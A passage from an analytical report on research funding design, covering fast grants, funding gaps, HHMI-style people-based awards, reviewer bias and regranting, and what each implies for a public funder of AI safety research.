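NSF allowed its officers to spend up to 5% of their funds on SGER grants, but a 2001 review found that they had spent only about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency did not reward its staff for taking risks. They also cite the high success rate as evidence of caution, since a bold program should have failed more often. This argument proves little, because they would presumably have taken a low success rate as a sign of either boldness or bad judgement.

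Their interviews point to a simpler explanation. Many NSF staff thought ordinary peer review already allowed sensible risks, so they saw little need for another route. Workload probably mattered too. At SGER's average grant size, an officer had to find, discuss and approve about 18 projects to spend $1 million, compared with perhaps two or three ordinary grants.

NSF replaced SGER in the late 2000s with two programs that also bypass outside review. EAGER supports early, untested ideas, and RAPID supports urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster. NSF's director urged program officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on them. By Lang's figures, the two together stayed below 3% of NSF's budget even in 2020 and have since declined. NSF's *Funding Information* states that the agency has no budget target for potentially transformative research. Two generations of officers have had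 permission to make fast grants and have mostly not used it. Lang proposes hiring managers who only make fast grants. This seems more likely to work than further encouragement, but NSF has not tried it.

NSF's permission to use internal review proved valuable during the pandemic. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that RAPID and EAGER usually get money to researchers in less than a month, while typical federal science grants take nine to twelve months. NSF made over 800 pandemic-related grants worth $140 million in 2020, almost all through internal review, and its grant-making peaked in May. NIH, which Congress requires to use outside reviewers for most of its awards, spent about ten times as much, and its grant-making peaked in September.

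Outside review can be fast, though. An NIH program to expand COVID testing used external reviewers and took 35 days on average to fund successful applicants. Its reviewers came mostly from industry, and some worked 40 hours a week for little or no pay. IFP doubts that volunteers would do this in normal times. A public AI safety funder could instead pay a few reviewers for a set two-week period, so that proposals would not have to wait for busy academics to find time.

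IFP also argues that NSF's speed did not obviously lower the quality of what it funded, and lists successes that include a widely used COVID data dashboard. A list of successes cannot show this, since it leaves out the failures. IFP's stronger point is the upper-tail argument, applied to a crisis, but this holds only where the worst a bad project can do is waste money. A reviewer who spends four minutes reading a proposal would probably not notice that an AI experiment could help attackers.

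### What a gap in funding costs a laboratory

The best evidence on delay comes from NIH grants that lapsed before NIH renewed them. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) uses payment records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose main grant lapsed for more than 30 days with laboratories whose grant was renewed on time. NIH eventually renewed all of these grants, so the two groups differed mainly in when they received the money.

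Laboratories with only one such grant cut their spending by about half over the 16 months around the expiry date. In the worst month, they spent 96% less than laboratories with no gap, and they took about nine months after the expiry to catch up. Most of the cut was in payments to staff. Laboratories with several grants kept their total spending steady because they could pay staff from another grant while they waited.

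Tham could not tell whether the gaps reduced the number of papers, because the estimates were too imprecise. NIH may also have renewed the projects it thought strongest first, so the interrupted laboratories might have differed from the others in ways that affected their later output. Such differences matter less for spending, which depends directly on having money in the account.

The staff fared worse than the laboratories. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked the same kind of university records to tax and census data. In laboratories with a single grant, an interruption made employees 3 percentage points, or 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of those who left US employment seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely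 to publish in a given year. People who stayed in work earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Graduate students and postdocs had the largest losses.

A lapse in an existing grant does more damage than a slow decision on a new one, because the laboratory can lose staff it has already hired. Many AI safety researchers are in the same position as the single-grant laboratories, since they work alone or in small non-profits that depend on one grant at a time. They can also get well-paid jobs at AI companies, so a public funder could lose a whole team during a three-month gap before renewal. Deciding on renewals well before the existing grant runs out would prevent this, with little loss in the quality of review.

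Fast review cannot help if the delay starts higher up. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that NIH made less than half as many competitive awards in the six months to March 31, 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. The US health department partly blamed a government shutdown. Michael Lauer, who once ran NIH's external grant-making, described the result in HealthDay (2026) as "lost time for all of us", because scientists were rewriting applications instead of doing research.

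### Fast grants for AI safety

Private funders have copied the idea in AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs websites and offices for the field, opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 with about $5 million. It closed the round on July 6 and said it would make decisions a month after that. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for research on scalable oversight and related problems. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship. OpenAI did not require experience in alignment.

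OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the application deadline, which was two months after the announcement, so someone who applied on the first day could wait about three months. The original Fast Grants answered people as they applied. A funder that holds applications until a deadline loses much of that speed, even if it then reviews them quickly.

Little is known about what either program achieved. Researchers have credited the OpenAI grants in published papers, but neither funder appears to have compared its grantees with the applicants it rejected. As with Fast Grants, it is therefore uncertain how much of the work would have happened without the funding. The OpenAI program also shows a risk of private funding. Many grantees had barely started when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, the group most likely to use their results, in May 2024, three months after the application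 deadline.

### Two and a half doublings

AI safety has a further reason to hurry, because the systems under study change while a proposal waits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on METR's largely software-based tasks this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a wait of *t* months, it therefore grows by a factor of

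2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>

| Wait for a decision | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (Fast Grants, second call) | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| One month (about the longest usual wait for RAPID and EAGER) | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Five months (1000 Ideas in Austria) | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Nine months | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Twelve months | 3.3 | 10 times |

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon of any public model at about 27 hours. Suppose a team proposes a safety test built from tasks that take an expert 100 hours, well beyond any current model. If the trend continues and the funding decision takes nine months, the horizon will be about 153 hours by then, and the test will be too easy before the team starts building it.

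The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Nine months would then cover 2.3 to 2.8 doublings. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, though, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the calculation is reasonable for today's models.

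METR's own work shows how quickly a test can become outdated. METR released its set of tasks in March 2025. By January 2026, METR (2026) had revised the set and was adding more long tasks so that it could still measure new models. In early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the benchmark as nearly saturated, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the latest model. The ten months between the release and the revision are about as long as NSF normally takes to go from call to award.

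Slow decisions therefore do the most damage to tests with a fixed set of tasks, studies of one model's peculiar behaviour, and defences tuned against this year's attacks. A mathematical proof about when a supervision method works does not go out of date, and neither does a screening system for synthetic DNA orders or a researcher's training. A nine-month delay sets such work back by nine months without ruining it, though the results may arrive too late for the decision they should have informed.

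Waiting even saves money on some projects. If a proposal is mainly routine programming, a model with a horizon nearly six times as long might do much of the work for a fraction of the budget. A funder could reasonably ask applicants which parts of their plan they expect to hand to an AI system within a year.

Judgement has so far been harder to automate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. So people who can design a good test are still scarce, even though each test may stay useful for less than a year. A grant for one specified test is a poor fit for these conditions, however quickly the funder awards it. Over a three-year grant, a team would see ten doublings, so the funder would do better to pay the team to keep replacing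 its tests than to hold it to the first one it proposed.

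## Funding people instead of projects: the evidence from HHMI

A grant that lets a team keep changing its plan is close to funding people instead of projects. The best-known example of funding people is the investigator program of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US non-profit that funds biomedical research. Advocates of this approach often rely on one comparison between HHMI investigators and similar scientists who depended on funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

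### Two ways to fund a biologist

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, set out how an HHMI appointment differed from an R01, NIH's standard project grant.

| | HHMI appointment | NIH R01 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually five years, and typically renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What the funder selects | A person, who can change direction at any time | A project, with experiments planned years ahead |
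| First renewal | Lenient, and more interested in new and uncertain projects than in achievements | As strict as any other review |
| After a refusal | Two more years of support | The money stops |
| Feedback | Detailed criticism from leading scientists, plus annual meetings | A written critique of the application, of uneven quality |

HHMI was lenient in practice too. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. Highly cited papers made renewal more likely at the second review but had no detectable effect at the first.

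Funding periods have lengthened since then. Azoulay and colleagues treat three years as typical for an R01, but Nintil, a blog that examined the study, points out that they pooled grants going back decades. Fewer than a tenth of R01s now run for three years or less, and five years is normal. HHMI has moved from five years to seven.

Project grants can also give scientists more freedom than their terms suggest. In 1980, NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in an application from the geneticist Mario Capecchi and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third. The method worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 2007. But he believed that NIH would have cut off his funding if he had not produced strong data in time, and a more cautious scientist would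 probably have taken the reviewers' advice.

### Why tolerating early failure encourages exploration

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models the choice Capecchi faced. A researcher works for two periods and chooses between two methods in each. The conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method's true success rate is unknown, but the researcher initially estimates it at 30%. One success raises the estimate to 70%, and one failure lowers it to 13%. A researcher who explores therefore tries the new method first, keeps it after a success, and returns to the conventional method after a failure. With these numbers, which are Manso's, the four possible sequences of success and failure have the following probabilities.

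| Results in the two periods | Conventional method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 21% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 9% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 35% |
| Failure, then failure | 25% | 35% |

If the funder renews support only after an early success, the conventional researcher has a 50% chance of renewal and the explorer has 30%. If the funder ignores the first period and rewards success in the second, the explorer has a 56% chance of being rewarded and the conventional researcher has 50%. Someone who does no real work succeeds only 25% of the time in Manso's example, so rewarding late success also discourages idleness, which tolerating failure alone would not do.

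The table also explains Manso's strange result that the best contract sometimes pays more for two failures than for a success followed by a failure. An explorer is more likely than a conventional researcher to fail twice, and much less likely to succeed and then fail.

Exploring isn't always worthwhile. Over two periods, the explorer expects 0.86 successes and the conventional researcher expects 1. If each keeps the method chosen after the first period, the explorer's expected total is higher only from the fifth period on. Other researchers can copy a better method, though, so exploration is worth more to a funder than to the person doing it. If three colleagues adopt the new method after seeing it succeed, one person's exploration raises the group's expected total even over two periods.

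Freedom to change direction matters as much as time. Azoulay and colleagues extended the model to a grant that ties the researcher to one project. With Manso's numbers, ten periods of the conventional method yield 5 expected successes, and trying a new method with the freedom to switch back yields 5.3. A researcher tied to the new method for all ten periods expects only 3, and so would never propose it.

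The theory also requires that the researcher get prompt feedback, to know when to switch, and that the funder commit itself in advance, because it will be tempted to stop paying after an early failure. Manso proved that in some cases no series of short contracts can induce exploration. This is a problem for a public funder whose legislature sets its budget every year. Manso gives university tenure as an example of a similar commitment (*Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008).

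*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) tested the idea in a laboratory experiment in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand under different pay schemes. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success finished with the stand in the best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary performance pay. The experiment supports the theory's account of motivation, but its participants risked much less than a scientist whose laboratory could close.

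### What happened to 73 investigators

Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995. Because HHMI gave them no information on the runners-up, they built a comparison group from 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields and relied mainly on NIH funding. The HHMI scientists were already ahead at the start, with an average of 8.5 published papers in the most cited 1% for their year, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

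To make the comparison fairer, they first estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier papers, NIH funding, gender, degree, type of laboratory and other facts. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no prize winner could match, and 45 prize winners whom HHMI would almost certainly not have chosen. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators. For example, a prize winner with a 50% estimated chance of appointment counted fully, and one with a 10% chance counted a ninth as much. Finally, they measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments and took the difference.

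The table shows the estimated effect of an HHMI appointment by this method and by two simpler ones.

| Papers published | Simple comparison of the groups | Change over time, unweighted | Change over time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +52% | +19% | +39% |
| In the most cited 5% | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| In the most cited 1% | +162% | +44% | +97% |

The estimated effect is larger for more highly cited papers under every method. Advocates usually quote the bottom right figure, sometimes as 96%. That figure is very imprecise because the sample was small and the scientists in it produced few of these papers. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 23% to 215%.

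The effect also took years to appear. The two groups published at similar rates for three years after the appointments. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only in the fourth or fifth year, so an evaluator who reported after two years would have found no effect.

HHMI scientists changed topics somewhat more than the prize winners did. Their earlier papers already included 8.5% of the subject keywords on their later ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. A wider range of journals cited the HHMI scientists' work. NIH reviewers also gave their grant applications worse scores, which Azoulay and colleagues interpret as a sign that NIH discourages exploration. They concede that scientists with HHMI money may have put less effort into those applications.

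The evidence that HHMI scientists' papers were more likely to fail is weaker than it looks, because these scientists published more papers of every kind. They published 35% more "flops", meaning papers that ranked lower in citations than anything they had published before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues emphasise this result because a program that merely picked stars should not produce more failures. By the same weighted comparisons, the HHMI scientists published about 26% more papers in total and 31–37% more flops, so an individual paper was only 4–9% more likely to be a flop. The sample is far too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

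### How much of the effect was selection

HHMI's judges read the candidates' papers and studied their plans, so they had information that a database does not contain. The statistical model explained only about 16% of the variation in who got an appointment. The weighted comparison may therefore overstate the effect of HHMI's money by including success that the scientists would have had anyway.

Nintil suggests that the weighting itself could mislead, because some prize winners may resemble HHMI investigators only because they have just had a few lucky years. Their output would then fall back, making the HHMI group appear to pull ahead. The comparison group's output of highly cited papers did decline after the appointment date, and Nintil notes that the study does not explain why.

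Azoulay and colleagues partly address the concern about selection. They measure changes within each scientist's career, which removes any fixed difference in talent. The weighted groups were on similar paths before the appointments, and their earlier work was about equally novel. Universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not apply on their own, although a university that knew what HHMI liked could have nominated its most adventurous people. The delay of four or five years is also some evidence against pure selection, since if judges had spotted promising unpublished results, the papers would probably have appeared sooner. But Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the judges were good at recognising future pioneers. A regression discontinuity might have settled the question, but HHMI's review did not produce the continuous scores that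 this design requires.

The gap is also smaller when the HHMI scientists are compared with a more similar group. MIT News reported in 2009 that, before any adjustment, they produced three times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. They produced only 50% more such papers than 92 scientists with NIH's MERIT awards, which go to highly promising projects, and about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT scientists.

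Even if the program caused the whole difference, freedom may not have been the reason. HHMI paid each investigator roughly $1 million a year by Nintil's estimate, while an R01 averaged $225,000 in direct costs in 2007. Azoulay and colleagues admit that HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar. They reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure if creative ideas are scarce, and that money alone does not obviously explain the change of topics. The evidence against prestige as the explanation is stronger. If the HHMI name alone attracted citations, papers written before an appointment should have gained citations after it, but another study by Azoulay found that they gained very few.

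The study also doesn't show that the model would work for ordinary applicants. Azoulay and colleagues warn that it covers only elite scientists, and that HHMI's feedback takes a lot of leading scientists' time, so its quality might fall if the program grew. They add that public agencies have to spread money across institutions, and that decisions about projects are easier to defend to politicians than decisions about people.

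HHMI's whole package probably helped its investigators, since every method gives a positive estimate. But a public funder has no good reason to expect the number of top papers to double, and the study does not show whether the funder should offer longer grants, more money or more freedom.

### Longer grants and job security

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used a survey experiment to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size. They offered 4,175 US professors a hypothetical grant of $100,000 to $2 million for two to ten years, with both the amount and the length set at random. From a list of five changes, such as riskier projects, faster work or new directions, each professor then picked the two most important that the grant would bring.

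Longer grants did not clearly increase risk-taking on average, but only among professors with tenure. Doubling the length raised the chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more for tenured professors than for untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure face a performance review too soon for a few more years of grant money to matter. HHMI's investigators mostly had tenure or were close to it, so the two studies are consistent. Professors with and without tenure put less emphasis on speed when the grant was longer.

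Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing projects. This makes it less likely that HHMI's scientists changed topics because they had more money, though the largest grant in the survey was $2 million in total.

Realistic changes to a grant, such as making it 15–30% longer or larger, changed the chance of professors picking a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The professors also valued money much more than time, and would give up only roughly $57,000 of a grant of about $780,000 for an extra year. These are answers to hypothetical questions from the 3% of professors who completed the survey. Respondents resembled the others in funding and publications, but someone who says that a long grant would make them bolder may not be bolder after getting one.

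Many AI safety researchers have no tenure and no prospect of it. The survey does not show that long grants would fail to make them bolder. An untenured professor with a seven-year grant can still lose the job, but an independent researcher living on such a grant has no separate job to lose, so seven years of salary might provide the security that tenure gives a professor. Nobody has tested this, and a two-year fellowship would almost certainly be too short to test it.

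### NIH's awards for people

NIH has also funded people instead of projects. Since 2004, its Pioneer Award has given a small number of scientists about $700,000 a year for five years on the basis of a CV and a short outline. Nintil summarises an evaluation of the 35 scientists who won it from 2004 to 2006. To avoid relying on citations alone, the evaluators asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 papers. Taking all the measures together, the Pioneers did about as well as HHMI investigators and better than the unsuccessful finalists, who did better than similar scientists with R01s.

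The award looked less impressive per dollar. The same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers as the Pioneers did, and more total citations. The Pioneers had more papers at the very top, so whether the program was good value depends on how much more a funder values an exceptional paper than an ordinary one. The finalists were also weaker than the winners before the award, so this comparison also has a selection problem.

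In an earlier report on the program, about 80% of unsuccessful applicants said they had pursued at least part of the research they had proposed, and 24% said they had pursued all of it, using other grants or no grant at all. So a person-based award may lead to little additional research when the funder picks people whom other funders also want. Of 21 winners, seven changed their topic and six thought their project had failed, which suggests that some of them used the freedom and took risks.

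In 2015, NIH started a broader scheme, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award. It runs about 30% longer than an ordinary grant and pays 10–20% less over that time. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others warned that they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that such a change in terms would alter researchers' strategies by only about one percentage point. They think grant terms matter more by affecting who applies.

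*Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) emphasises the value of the opposite approach, staged grants, in which a funder pays for a first step and decides later whether to continue. Staged grants are compatible with Manso's theory if the funder judges the researcher separately from the idea. In the two-method example, one failure cuts the new method's expected success rate to 13%, so the researcher should drop the method but keep the funding, because they are no less able than before. Milestone payments, which some UK safety grants use, would need a rule that lets researchers replace a milestone once they learn it was the wrong one.

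### Early winners keep winning

Funding people relies on track records, which partly reflect earlier luck with funders. Thijs Bol and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a Dutch award for young scientists. According to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, they compared the six winners just above the funding line with the six candidates just below it. The two groups' applications were very hard to tell apart.

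The narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes this to winners having more resources to write further applications and to many losers no longer competing. Sociologists call this accumulation of advantage the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew.

The advantage does not always last, and it does not prove that winners do better research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* followed young scientists who narrowly won or missed an NIH grant. Those who missed received $0.29 million less from NIH over the next five years, but the gap disappeared in the five years after that, and they later outperformed the narrow winners. Part of their lead may be because some of the weaker losers left science. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*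 repeated both analyses. One of its reviewers was very convinced by the evidence that the Matthew effect also occurs elsewhere, but wanted a more direct statement about the benefit of an early setback.

A funder that counts past grants as evidence of ability risks rewarding the same luck twice. HHMI's judges counted them because they took an NIH grant as a sign that a scientist could manage a laboratory. The risk is greater in AI safety, where a few private funders have made many of the early grants. An applicant may have a thin CV only because one of these funders turned them down three years ago. A public funder could hide past awards from its reviewers and ask them to judge what applicants have produced, given how much money they had.

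### Choosing people who have little to show

HHMI's investigators had published an average of 33 papers by the time they were appointed, about half of them in the most cited 5%. Few applicants in AI safety could offer a comparable record. Many are students or come from physics, mathematics or software engineering. Success in another field shows that someone can finish difficult research, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell which safety problems matter, and rival schools of thought would disagree about who can.

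Alternatively, a funder can get to know candidates personally. Nintil quotes the notes of Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences program at the Rockefeller Foundation for over 20 years. Weaver advised staff to visit scientists in their laboratories and homes, build a network of frank advisers, and reject any candidate they hesitated about. This method takes a lot of staff time and favours people the advisers already know. A public funder would also struggle to justify a rejection to the applicant on the basis of an officer's hesitation.

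A more defensible approach is to give newcomers a short award so they can build a record, then give some of them a long appointment. Manso's theory implies that newcomers will choose safe projects if the funder gives long appointments only to those whose first project succeeded. The funder should instead judge whether the first project tested something worth knowing and whether the researcher responded sensibly to the result, much as HHMI looked for new and uncertain projects in its first review. No study has compared this way of selecting people with ordinary review.

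Freedom to change direction is probably more valuable in AI safety than in biomedicine, because a new model can make a planned experiment pointless within months. Total freedom would be unwise, though, since a researcher with seven years of unconditional money could drift into making AI systems more capable, which companies already pay for. The funder could let researchers choose any project within its definition of safety, but check new directions for possible harm.

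The UK already funds people in AI on a large scale, but for purposes other than safety research. On 16 November 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, who will share more than £39 million, an average of nearly £2 million each. Three came through a scheme meant to attract leading AI researchers to the UK, and 17 through one that helps experts in other disciplines use AI. UKRI promises the fellows freedom but also describes each featured fellow by a project, so the fellowships mix funding for people with funding for projects.

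Neither scheme lists AI safety among its aims. Of the projects UKRI highlights, the closest to AI safety uses the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for detecting extremely rare events. OpenAI's fellowships for graduate students did target alignment, but they lasted only one year, and HHMI's investigators did not outperform their comparison group until their fourth or fifth year.

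## Who should choose: panels, program managers, regrantors or applicants

The less a funder asks applicants to specify in advance, the more it relies on the judgement of whoever selects the grants. In AI safety, the people who know enough to judge an application have often worked with the applicant, competed with them for grants, or employed them. Excluding everyone with such a connection may leave only reviewers who cannot tell a good interpretability experiment from a bad one, but without any exclusions the funder will struggle to convince rejected applicants that reviewers did not favour their friends.

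### What closeness does to a reviewer's judgement

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers knew more about the quality of projects in their own area but were also more biased about them. The benefit of their knowledge "weakly" outweighed the harm from their bias.

An earlier draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), explains how Li separated the two effects in almost 100,000 applications. Li needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications too. NIH applicants often propose work that they have nearly finished, so Li counted citations to papers that each applicant published on the same topic as the application, but too soon for the grant to have affected them.

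Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison could make merit look like favouritism. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four years and do most of the initial reviewing, and temporary members, who have similar scientific records but less influence. To separate merit from favouritism, Li compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members.

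Each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, from about 21.4% to 22.1%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality would have. But scores tracked quality over 50% more closely for applicants whom at least one permanent member had cited. If committees had treated these applicants like everyone else, the research they funded would have been 2–3% worse, measured by citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports the final article's estimate as about 3%.

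A simple version of Li's model shows when a biased expert is still worth consulting. Suppose the values of proposals are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the funder could otherwise spend the money on something worth 6. An expert sees each proposal's true value, but gets a private benefit worth *B* points if a related proposal wins, and so recommends everything above 6 − *B*. For *B* up to 4, following this advice instead of always choosing the alternative gains the funder an average of

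(16 − *B*²) / 20 points per proposal

An unbiased expert adds 0.8 points, one with a bias of 2 points adds 0.6, and one with a bias of 4 points adds nothing. A neutral reviewer who can only judge whether a proposal is in the better half, and is right 80% of the time, adds 0.25 points. The biased expert is therefore the better adviser until the bias exceeds about 3.3 points, which is more than half the value of the alternative.

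Li's result supports using reviewers who work on the same topics as the applicants. It does not support using reviewers with close ties to an applicant, such as friends or a former employer, because NIH rules had already excluded co-authors, advisers and colleagues. Using citations to measure quality is also a problem for AI safety. If one school of thought dominated both the panel and the literature, the panel could favour its own school, that school's researchers would cite the resulting papers, and the panel's bias would look like expertise in the citation data.

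In the medical school experiment, by contrast, reviewers were harsher on anonymous proposals close to their own expertise. Specialists may judge the work more strictly but favour people whose research they use. That would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

### The complaint about AI safety grantmakers

Critics say that staff at private AI safety funders favour work resembling their own. Many of these staff come from research or from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers. So they may see the merits of a research proposal more easily than those of a policy advocacy plan, and may know the researchers personally. Rejected applicants also complain that they get no scores or specific reasons, so they can't tell whether the funder made an informed judgement or just preferred the familiar.

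The usual reply is that someone who has never done this kind of work cannot judge it well. Li's findings support this when all the proposals are in the grantmaker's own area, but much less when the grantmaker has to choose between areas. An interpretability researcher comparing an interpretability project with an advocacy project may be biased towards the first and know little about the second, so their expertise does not offset the bias. A funder can reduce this problem by giving each area its own budget and evaluators.

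Written criteria would also help, although some grantmakers worry that applicants would tailor their work to them. A public funder has less freedom to do without written criteria, because it has to give reasons that an auditor can check. Favouritism may also discourage people from applying. Li told the American Economic Association that a "very clubby" field can put off students from minorities or rural institutions, and losing them would be a serious problem for a field as small as AI safety.

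### Program managers with discretion

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government funder of high-risk energy technology, leaves most of the choice to a program director but also collects outside reviews. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses those reviews to compare the directors' choices with those a ranking by score would have produced.

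ARPA-E hires technical experts as program directors for renewable three-year terms. Each director designs a program around a technical goal, gets about three outside reviews per proposal, and reads the applicants' replies. The director then recommends projects to the agency's head, who almost always agrees.

The directors used this freedom. Of 165 projects that finished by the end of 2015, 55% had average scores too low to win under a simple ranking. Under random selection that share would have been about 69%, so the directors followed the scores only loosely. Among proposals with the same average, they were more likely to fund those on which reviewers disagreed. A proposal benefited from one high score and was not clearly hurt by one low score. The directors also tended to choose proposals that a reviewer had called "creative", which suggests that the written comments influenced them too.

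The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. The one clear exception was that projects whose lowest score would have ruled them out were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. The other comparisons are imprecise. For example, projects with low average scores could have been anywhere from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication.

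These results do not show that directors choose better than panels, because Goldstein and Kearney could not observe what happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected. A director presumably funds a low-scoring proposal only for some other good reason, so funded projects with low scores could do as well as those with high scores even if the scores were informative. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding.

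For AI safety, the best argument for a program manager is that one person sees the whole portfolio. The median ARPA-E reviewer read six proposals and could not have known whether the program already had similar projects. ARPA-E's directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they deliberately funded different technical approaches, and an AI safety manager could do the same with rival schools of thought. But a manager who believed in only one school could exclude the others more thoroughly than any mixed panel could.

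The fixed terms may explain why these directors took risks while NSF's officers left most of their money for exploratory grants unspent. People who expect to leave in three years have less reason to protect a career at the agency. A funder could also use fixed terms to rotate control between schools of thought.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has its own AI safety program, also relies on program directors with limited terms. The 2022 law that created ARIA exempted it from freedom of information rules, so outsiders depend largely on what it publishes voluntarily. In *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, Buck (2022) urged ARIA and other new agencies to vary their methods deliberately so they could later tell what had worked.

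ARPA-E has more of the checks that a public funder needs. Outside reviewers assess every proposal, the agency's head approves each choice, and another director takes over when one has a conflict of interest. An AI safety funder should also require a written explanation whenever a manager overrules the reviewers, and publish how often this happens.

### Regrantors and nominations

Regrantors spend part of a funder's budget but usually keep a job in the field. They are therefore well placed to notice a promising student or an unfashionable idea before anyone submits a formal application. They also find it harder to avoid conflicts of interest than program managers, who normally leave the field for a few years. Private donors to AI safety have used regrantors, for instance through the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and later through Manifund, an online funding platform. No study seems to have compared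 regrantors' choices with a panel's among the same applicants.

Much of regranting's likely effect comes from letting several people approve grants independently. Suppose each of ten regrantors has a 20% chance of backing a good but unusual proposal. If the applicant approaches all ten and they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. The same arithmetic applies to dangerous proposals. If each regrantor has a 10% chance of overlooking a serious hazard, there is a 65% chance that at least one will overlook it. A public funder could leave judgments of merit to individual regrantors but keep a central check for harm. It would also need to bar grants to a regrantor's colleagues, employees and recent co-authors, cap the size of each grant, and publish who approved it and why.

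Under a nomination system, experts decide who may apply and the funder makes the final choice. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, adopted this system for a grant program with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Its page *Grantmaking* explains that limited evaluation capacity restricts it to researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, and that it plans to open public calls. The four grants listed there went to researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. That is too few to show a pattern, but a system that depends on whom experts know is likely to favour established universities. It may also have low additionality, since other funders will often want to support the same people.

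When a funder limits how many applications each university may submit, universities choose which ones go forward. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes a UKRI scheme that allowed one lead application per organisation. A review commissioned by UKRI warned that such limits shift the work of selection to universities, and reported anecdotal evidence that some have too little experience to do it well. Such limits would also exclude independent AI safety researchers, who have no institution to nominate them.

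With nominations, most rejections happen before anyone applies, so they leave no record. A public funder would have to publish the list of nominators, limit how many people each can propose, and record how nominators know their nominees. It should also keep an open route for people without contacts, perhaps with a one-page form and a random draw to select as many applications as it can evaluate.

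### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, applicants score one another's proposals. UKRI (2025) tried it for fellowships on how AI affects science, reasoning that in an emerging area without "a deep pool of established figures", the applicants might be the best judges available. That reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI safety.

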